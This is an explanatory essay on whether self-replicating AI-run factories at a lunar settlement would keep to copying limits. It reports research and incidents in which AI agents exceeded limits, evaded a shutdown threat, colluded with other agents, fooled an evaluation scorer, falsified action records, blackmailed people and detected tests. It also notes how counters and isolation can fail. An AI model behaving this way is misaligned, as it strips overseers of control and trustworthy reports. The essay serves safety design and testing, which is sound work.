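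A generation limit that stopped the growth at four factories would stretch the job to 27 years, so getting round the limit would save more than 19 years. The factory would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would not deliver any metal for the first six years. These figures are an illustration and do not come from a published study. The example also assumes that the limit is not part of the machine's goal. If the goal were to deliver the metal with no more than four factories, the machine would gain nothing by building a fifth. The risk of a machine evading its limit therefore depends largely on whether designers can make the limit part of its goal.

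*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that a machine will not necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it. More power might help it reach many goals, but agents usually have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one. Hardly any shopkeepers poison their competitors, for example, even though they could make more money by doing so. According to the paper, anyone predicting a catastrophe would have to show that machines care so little about the consequences that they would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity in exchange for power.

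That is a demanding standard for the whole of humanity, but a factory could ruin a settlement by taking one ice deposit. The objection also assumes that the machine has another goal that would restrain it, which the metal factory does not. A machine whose goals included the settlers' welfare might behave differently, provided it understood what they needed.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to formalize the claim that they will, and finds at least an element of truth in it. But he thinks the claim may predict little, because ranking a machine's options by power sometimes requires knowing its final goals. For example, a sunny ridge might give more power to a factory that smelts metal, while an ice deposit might give more to one that makes rocket fuel. Settlers who didn't know the factory's goal couldn't use the general argument to decide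 which site to guard.

Tarsney finds the argument more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Few machines on Earth would have that chance, but a factory beside 110 people who share one air plant might have it locally. This extends his conclusion to a case he does not discuss.

### Whether caution would hold the machines back

An intelligent machine might also see good reasons to limit its own copying. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* predicts slow replication among the stars, with audits to check the copying. Each probe would make two or three others from local material, and the civilisation that launched the probes could still shut down any of them. The paper argues that the danger of runaway machines is a reason to control expansion rather than abandon it.

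It does not specify who would be at risk from runaway copies. They might threaten the AI itself, since altered copies could compete with it for ice and sunlight. The AI would then have a reason to check every copy for errors, which would protect the settlers from mutant machines. But the checks would also keep the copies faithful to the AI's goal. If that goal required the settlers' ridge, accurate, well-coordinated machines would be worse for the settlers than faulty ones.

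A strategic AI might also hold back in case people saw the machines multiplying and shut everything down. This would protect the settlers better, but only while they or people on Earth could still carry out a shutdown. That would become harder as the factory built its own power supply and stockpiled parts.

The paper's idea of slow growth would not help much on the Moon. With two or three copies per generation, the number of probes would at least double each time. The expansion is slow because the probes have to travel between stars, and at a hundredth of the speed of light even the nearest star is more than 400 years away. Factories on the Moon would not have to make that journey. The paper also suggests that ethical probes might observe living worlds without landing and use airless bodies instead. That rule would protect Earth but could send the machines to the Moon, which is airless.

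This is a conceptual argument about civilisations nobody has observed. Such restraint would protect settlers only if they could read the audits themselves and act on a bad result.

### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

Experiments on current AI give some evidence about both ability and behaviour, though only for software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of tests called RepliBench to measure skills that an AI system would need to spread across the internet. The tests cover obtaining the model's own files, obtaining computing power, starting a copy, and keeping the copy running.

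According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent on the same 11. The models were best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to start copies and keep them running. The tasks are simpler than their real equivalents, and a system spreading in the real world would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. With four steps and a 60 per cent chance at each, it would succeed about 13 per cent of the time, before allowing for detection. AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

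*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes a newer experiment that tested whole attempts. Palisade Research, an American group, told AI models to break into deliberately weak computers and get working copies running there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most successful, at 81 per cent of tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a small Alibaba model each succeeded in 33 per cent, and a larger Alibaba model in 19 per cent. The technology news site The Decoder reports that an Anthropic model from May 2025 had succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time.

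In one run, the small Alibaba model received a single prompt and spread through computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the run while the last copy was still working.

The 81 per cent figure comes from an experiment in which the models were following orders, so it measures what they could do, not what they would choose to do. The Alibaba models copied their own files, but the Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs and installed an Alibaba model instead. Real networks are also often better protected than the test computers. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using such systems than about AI getting out of control on its own. This makes the hostile sender a more plausible threat to a settlement, since a sender might not need to land any hardware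 if the settlers' computers were poorly protected.

### Whether they keep to limits on copying

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, came closer to testing a generation limit. They gave 21 AI models the job of running an online service on a cluster of computers and counted the copies of the service each model started. They did not tell the models to make copies. In the first setting, demand rose until the service slowed down, and a few extra copies would fix the problem. Each model had ten trials.

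Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72B, an Alibaba model, both solved the problem every time. Claude added two copies per trial, which was enough. Qwen added between six and seven on average, and more than it needed in all ten trials. The two models would have scored equally on a test that recorded only success. Across the whole study, Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the models had a pronounced tendency to make too many copies.

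They then repeated the task with four of the models and an explicit ban on using the cluster's resources, which ruled out new copies. OpenAI's o4-mini had made copies in nine of its ten trials and now did so in two. A smaller Qwen model still made copies in nine. The paper's text says the Claude models complied perfectly, but its results table shows this only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the table, Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every trial despite the ban.

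In a further variant, the researchers kept the ban and warned the models that they would be shut down if they failed. The o4-mini model made copies in three of ten trials, up from two. Zhang and colleagues call this a concerning tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but one extra trial could easily be chance.

The second setting changed the models' behaviour much more. An outside process kept shutting down copies of the service, and each model had instructions to keep the service continuously available. Claude Sonnet 4, which had never made too many copies in the first setting, now did so in nine trials out of ten. Qwen-2.5-72B dropped from ten trials to none. A model that kept to its limits in one setting therefore did not reliably do so in the other.

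Zhang and colleagues describe this setting as survival pressure. But making more copies was also a way of following the instructions, so the result does not show that the models valued their own survival. That may make it more relevant to a settlement. People who depended on a factory for air would naturally tell it to keep the oxygen flowing whatever happened, and a machine could read that as permission to override a limit on its growth.

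The study also offers some evidence that more thinking can help machines keep to their limits. When a Qwen model reasoned step by step before acting, it made too many copies in 80 per cent of trials in the first setting, compared with 100 per cent without reasoning. For a smaller version, the rate fell from 70 to 50 per cent. With ten trials each, both differences amount to only two trials, but they count against the idea that a machine becomes less obedient as it thinks more.

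Machines might also protect one another. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which some AI models, given a simple task, disabled shutdown and deceived people to preserve other models. It also mentions Anthropic's 2025 tests of 16 models, in which models from several developers sometimes engaged in harmful behaviour such as blackmail. Such tests deliberately put models under pressure, so they show that this behaviour is possible but provide little evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use. Still, settlers who planned to use their own machines to disable a runaway factory would need to know whether those machines would do it.

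### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents broke a limit during an OpenAI computer-security evaluation, which was not a test of replication. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

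The agents recognised that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible to complete, which the evaluation's designers had not intended. A factory could also be given an impossible task by accident. If its owners demanded 10,000 tons of metal within ten years but limited it to four factories, it could not obey both orders.

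METR also found that agents working together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that the falsifications were easily noticed tests of the technique, and that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. He adds that most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". An owner would also want persistence in a factory that had to work for years without supervision.

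The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and their remit did not include assessing how well the company's safeguards worked.

### From software to factories

None of this shows that AI could build a factory from rock. OpenAI had launched the agents in the Hugging Face incident, so they did not multiply by themselves. The models in the other experiments started copies on computers that people had built, supplied with power and connected to a network. A copy of a program takes minutes or hours to make, whereas NASA's group allowed its seed a year. No space settlement exists, so no AI system has run the machinery of one.

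The experiments are more relevant to control than to manufacture. They show that some AI systems exceed a limit that conflicts with their task, while others keep to it. If the factory's software could run on the computers that control the settlement's rovers and air plant, it might take over part of the settlement without making any new machines.

### Limits that work without the machine's cooperation

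Designers can judge a safeguard by asking whether it would still work if the machine did its best to get past it. A generation counter might fail, because it relies on the machine to read the counter and stop itself. Stop signals, regular requests for permission and instructions not to build more probes have the same weakness. A factory that can repair itself could remove the step that makes it stop.

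Error-correcting codes can't fix a badly chosen goal. If the machines write the records of what they have done, those records depend on the machines' cooperation. The settlers' own camera can record what happens without relying on the machines to cooperate, provided they can't reach it or alter its pictures.

Receive-only radios make it harder for machines to cooperate, but AI agents at OpenAI found a way to communicate even though the company had meant to isolate them. A large model can still plan when its neural weights are fixed. These measures may slow a machine that is trying to exceed its limits, but settlers shouldn't rely on them to stop it.

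A missing material or machine limits a factory whatever its intentions, as long as the factory can't make, steal or replace what it lacks. The missing item could be a processor or an assembler. A power line with a switch that only the settlers can reach also limits the factory regardless of its intentions. This kind of limit suits intelligent machines particularly well because the processors they need for planning are also the parts that would be hardest for a lunar factory to make.

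Settlers could strengthen a permission system by handing over the processors for one more factory, with no spares, instead of sending a message that allows it. A forged message would then achieve nothing. Broadcast instructions also work without the machines' cooperation, as long as people run the transmitter and the machines can't record the instructions.

Limits of this kind still depend on people. Settlers who breathe the factory's oxygen might hand over the processors if the supply fell, whether the machine had reduced it deliberately or a pump had failed. An independent air plant would let them refuse. They would also have to keep their own computers off the factory's network, since withholding processors achieves little if the factory's software can run on the settlement's computers.

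### Tests before launch

Engineers should first test how the machine behaves when it can't reach its target without breaking a limit. They could connect the factory's software to a simulated site, set a production target that the four permitted factories could not meet, and see whether it reported the problem or built a fifth. They should vary the situation widely, because the models that Zhang and colleagues tested behaved so differently in the two settings.

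Ten trials would be far too few. Software that broke the limit a quarter of the time would still pass all ten independent trials about once in 18 attempts. To be 95 per cent confident that the software would break a limit less than once in 100 trials, engineers would need about 300 trials without a failure. To be as confident that it would do so less than once in 1,000 trials, they would need about 3,000.

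Engineers would also have to test many copies together. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask after an incident, among other things, whether copies of a model colluded, whether the agent actively deceived people, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. Engineers could ask all of these questions before launch, in a simulation with hundreds of factories. They could also order one machine to shut down another and see whether it obeyed.

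The software might behave well in a test only because it detected that it was being tested. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming and found none, but in a few cases models detected the evaluation and behaved differently. A rehearsal with real diggers and furnaces would be harder than a simulation to distinguish from the mission, but it would cost much more.

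Limits that don't need the machine's cooperation, such as withholding a part to keep a factory from copying itself, need a different kind of test. A team of engineers, helped by AI systems, tries to make the factory copy itself without that part. If they succeed, the designers have to find a better part to withhold.

When a machine fails any of these tests, training it to pass that test may hide the fault without removing it. METR also wants investigators to ask whether a developer's planned fix would correct the root cause, which might lie in a particular training run. Engineers would have to repeat the tests on the corrected software and on every later update, because a radio signal can replace the software of a factory on Mars far faster than engineers can test it.
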